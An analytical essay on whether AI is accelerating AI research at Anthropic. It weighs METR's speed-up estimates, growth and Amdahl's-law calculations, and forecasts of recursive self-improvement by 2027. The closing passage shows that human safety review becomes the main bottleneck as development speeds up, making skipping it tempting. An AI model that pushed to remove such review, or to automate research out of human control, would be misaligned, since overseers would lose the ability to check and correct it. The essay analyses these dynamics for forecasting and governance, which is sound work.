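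The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

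These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. Suppose a company's best score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The rate of progress has doubled if every point represents the same gain in ability, but it hasn't changed if points above 110 are half as hard to gain.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could also make the later rise look larger than it was.

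The unreleased models that Anthropic let METR include are evidence on the other side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these newer models rule out a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. With public models alone, one could still argue for that pattern.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

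That second account describes faster research under human direction. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". In a separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D, but was uncertain.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety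 and capabilities.

The public figures show some acceleration, but they aren't enough to tell whether it was slight or nearly threefold. The twofold estimate depends on METR's judgement of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. That judgement still deserves weight because METR kept sole control of its conclusions and, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

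### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the version of the threshold that took effect in July is met only if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute or other inputs.

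In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true speedup was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private report.

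In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already passed it.

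The answer depends on details that the public evidence can't settle. METR's comparison period may include a slow stretch, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate. The share of the increase due to AI also matters. If the rate of progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic could cross the threshold without its research becoming autonomous, because the policy measures speed and a company could double its pace with people still directing every project. Anthropic's February risk report didn't clearly separate speed from autonomy, and METR (2026) objected in its May review that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

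### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. The calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by a factor *S* for better software, meaning better algorithms and network designs. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{total}} = g_C + g_S$$

Suppose total growth becomes *a* times as fast while training compute keeps to its old trend. Software has to supply all the extra growth, so it must speed up by

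$$\frac{g_S^{\text{new}}}{g_S^{\text{old}}} = a + (a-1)\,\frac{g_C}{g_S^{\text{old}}}$$

When *a* is 2, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast if compute previously contributed half as much growth as software, and 3 times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times.

Software progress in turn needs both labour, *L*, and compute for experiments, *K*. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, called Cobb-Douglas, with equal weights:

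$$g_S \propto L^{0.5} K^{0.5}$$

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the rate of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software progress, which implies 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and compute used to grow fast enough to offset this. If hiring continues at the same rate as before, help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace.

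Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to living through ten days for every day that passes outside, with thinking, reading and meetings all ten times faster. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would add less, because the ten people would have to coordinate.

Squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. Here is the same calculation, before the adjustment for harder ideas, for several of METR's estimates:

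| Overall acceleration | Software speed-up | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

The public data is therefore compatible with anything from a modest to an implausibly large improvement in researchers' productivity. The table also assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration and that equal steps on the index correspond to equal steps in the logarithm of effective compute.

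The weights given to labour and compute matter less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With these weights, speeding up software by a factor of 2.5 to 3 takes 5.3 to 7.4 times as much labour, instead of 6.3 to 9 times as much.

A more serious objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use compute to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. If labour and experiment compute both triple, software progress triples too, without a ninefold speed-up in labour.

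Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%. As a rough illustration, Greenblatt's weights imply that if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But Anthropic's incentive to add chips doesn't show how many it added. Who should get the credit is also debatable, since extra chips would have been less useful if AI hadn't supplied more ideas worth testing.

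Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. People can also feel faster without producing more useful work.

### The part that stays slow

If some of the work can't be sped up, it eventually sets the pace. Let *s* be the share of the original working time that stays as slow as before, and let everything else become *k* times faster. The total speed-up is

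$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}} \leq \frac{1}{s}$$

If a fifth of the work doesn't get faster, the whole can become at most five times faster, however good the agents are at the rest. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The formula offers a check on Cotra's estimate. For researchers' labour to be ten times faster, less than 10% of it can have stayed at human speed. If agents made the rest 20 times faster, the most that can have stayed at human speed is about 5%, or two hours of a forty-hour week. Yet OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge its results, and Anthropic estimated in August that Claude led only about a quarter of its research work. AI may also speed up this human judgement, for instance by summarising evidence, but if it doesn't, Cotra's estimate of ten looks too high.

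Waiting for experiments limits progress in the same way. Imagine a project that used to take 100 hours, with 50 for coding and analysis, 10 for human judgement and 40 for waiting while experiments ran:

| What changes | Coding and analysis | Judgement | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 h | 10 h | 40 h | 100 h | 1 |
| Agents do the coding and analysis 20 times faster | 2.5 h | 10 h | 40 h | 52.5 h | 1.9 |
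| Agents take over judgement as well, also 20 times faster | 2.5 h | 0.5 h | 40 h | 43 h | 2.3 |
| People keep judgement; experiments take half as long | 2.5 h | 10 h | 20 h | 32.5 h | 3.1 |
| Agents take over judgement; experiments take half as long | 2.5 h | 0.5 h | 20 h | 23 h | 4.3 |

In this example, once agents do the coding, removing people entirely speeds up development less than halving the time experiments take would. A laboratory with no human researchers could be slower than one with human researchers and more chips.

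O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that even if a team at Anthropic can write and debug its experiments in hours, it still needs chips, power and clean data to run them. As labour gets faster, progress therefore depends more on hardware and on checking the results.

Amdahl's law underestimates the speed-up if people can change how they work. It assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but when coding becomes much faster, researchers can run twenty rough tests instead of thinking hard about which two to run. A Cobb-Douglas model allows for this substitution. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.8 under Amdahl's law and 2.8 under Cobb-Douglas. As coding gets faster still, the speed-up approaches 2 under Amdahl's law but grows without limit under Cobb-Douglas.

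Anthropic's code output offers a partial test of how much these limits matter. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this couldn't happen if work other than coding were a strict bottleneck and researchers wrote only useful code. Someone who used to spend half the week coding could at most double their other work if they stopped coding entirely, so they would need at most twice as much code.

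But much of the extra code may be worth little. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa lists several reasons, including longer code for the same function and tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a rough figure from METR's 2025 trial, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold.

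Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. Productivity would have had to quadruple in about six months to reach Cotra's figure of 10 times by October. The gap may be smaller, because Kwa's figure excludes help with work other than coding.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR considered a further doubling or something much larger. The finding is plausible over a year. Kwa says that compute is tripling annually, which by Greenblatt's weights increases research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year even if labour doesn't change. Researchers can also design experiments that need less compute.

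The finding is weaker evidence about what happens once research is ten or fifty times faster, because the maximum speedup rises only as the slow share of the work shrinks. Cutting that share from 20% to 10% raises the maximum from 5 times to 10 times, and cutting it from 10% to 5% raises it to 20 times. Speeding up the last few percent of the work therefore matters far more than speeding up the first half did, and those few percent probably include the tasks agents are worst at, such as deciding whether a strange result is real.

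### Other measures of the speed-up

Few experiments have measured how AI affects research. In one of them, the November pilot, METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and those with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment matters because better researchers might otherwise choose the better model.

The 1.8 figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also covers only active human time, which would leave out much of the waiting that limits real projects. If Fable 5 made all of a company's researchers 1.8 times as fast with the same experiment compute, software progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast under Greenblatt's weights.

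Some estimates of how work with AI compares to work without it come from surveys, which depend on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Respondents expected the value of their work in March 2027 to be 2.5 times what it would be without AI.

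If Anthropic's staff overestimated to the same degree, their poll result of 12 would correspond to a gain in value of about 6 to 8. The gain might be even smaller, since experienced open-source developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to their inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic.

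Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having all employees work four times faster at everything. By Cotra's reasoning, Anthropic may have passed that level of usefulness within months.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said its researchers were writing code faster, running more experiments and often using several agents at once. It also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

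OpenAI's November follow-up separates inputs, such as spending on agents compared with labour costs, from outputs, such as code, experiments and scores on its version of the Epoch index. Most of these measure activity. A laboratory that runs three times as many experiments may learn three times as much, or it may be running experiments it would once have rejected as pointless. The index comes closest to measuring better models, but it has the same problem with units as Anthropic's.

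### What the forecasts assume

In the most aggressive forecasts, recursive self-improvement takes off in 2027, with AI building better AI that builds still better AI. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

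Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. Todd expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks the research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

Such extrapolations depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August, but two points can't show which curve is right. A straight line through them reaches 100% in early 2028. On an S-shaped curve, the odds (the share Claude led divided by the share it didn't) rise by the same factor in each period. They rose at least 35-fold in those six months, and another 35-fold rise would take the share to about 92% by February 2027.

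Even at 100% on this scale, research would still involve people, because a person supervises the tasks that Claude leads. To be autonomous, agents would also have to choose the tasks and notice their own mistakes. InnovationEval and the study by Kirgis and colleagues found agents weak at this kind of work. Forecasts of a takeoff in 2027 can be right only if agents' judgement improves about as fast as their coding has, or if coding skill and the sheer number of experiments make up for poor judgement.

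Forecasts based on time horizons assume that as agents finish longer tasks, they will eventually be able to do whole jobs. After METR's January update, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and gave a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still meant a tenfold increase per year. However, if Naam is right that horizons on benchmarks are far longer than in real work, this growth is weaker evidence of when agents could run a laboratory.

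OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after Todd's date, and to keep people in charge. It says the decision to pursue rapid self-improvement should depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. To meet its target, OpenAI would need models that can complete long tasks, but it could still employ people to direct and approve the work.

O'Shei's argument suggests slower change even if agents become good at long tasks, because a perfect research agent would still have to wait for experiments and check their results. Tadepalli's version implies that if experiment compute explains much of the acceleration, governments could slow it by restricting that compute.

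The past year gives reason to be cautious about slow forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. This gap is a good reason to expect further acceleration under human direction in 2027. It is weaker evidence that people will become unnecessary, because the work that has sped up most is the easiest to check.

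Companies could also choose to keep people overseeing development, and this would hold them back more as the rest of the work got faster. Suppose a company spends 20 weeks developing a model and two weeks on safety tests that people have to review. If development becomes ten times faster and the review doesn't, the whole cycle falls from 22 weeks to four, and review takes up half of it. Skipping the review would then cut the cycle by 50%, compared with 9% before.
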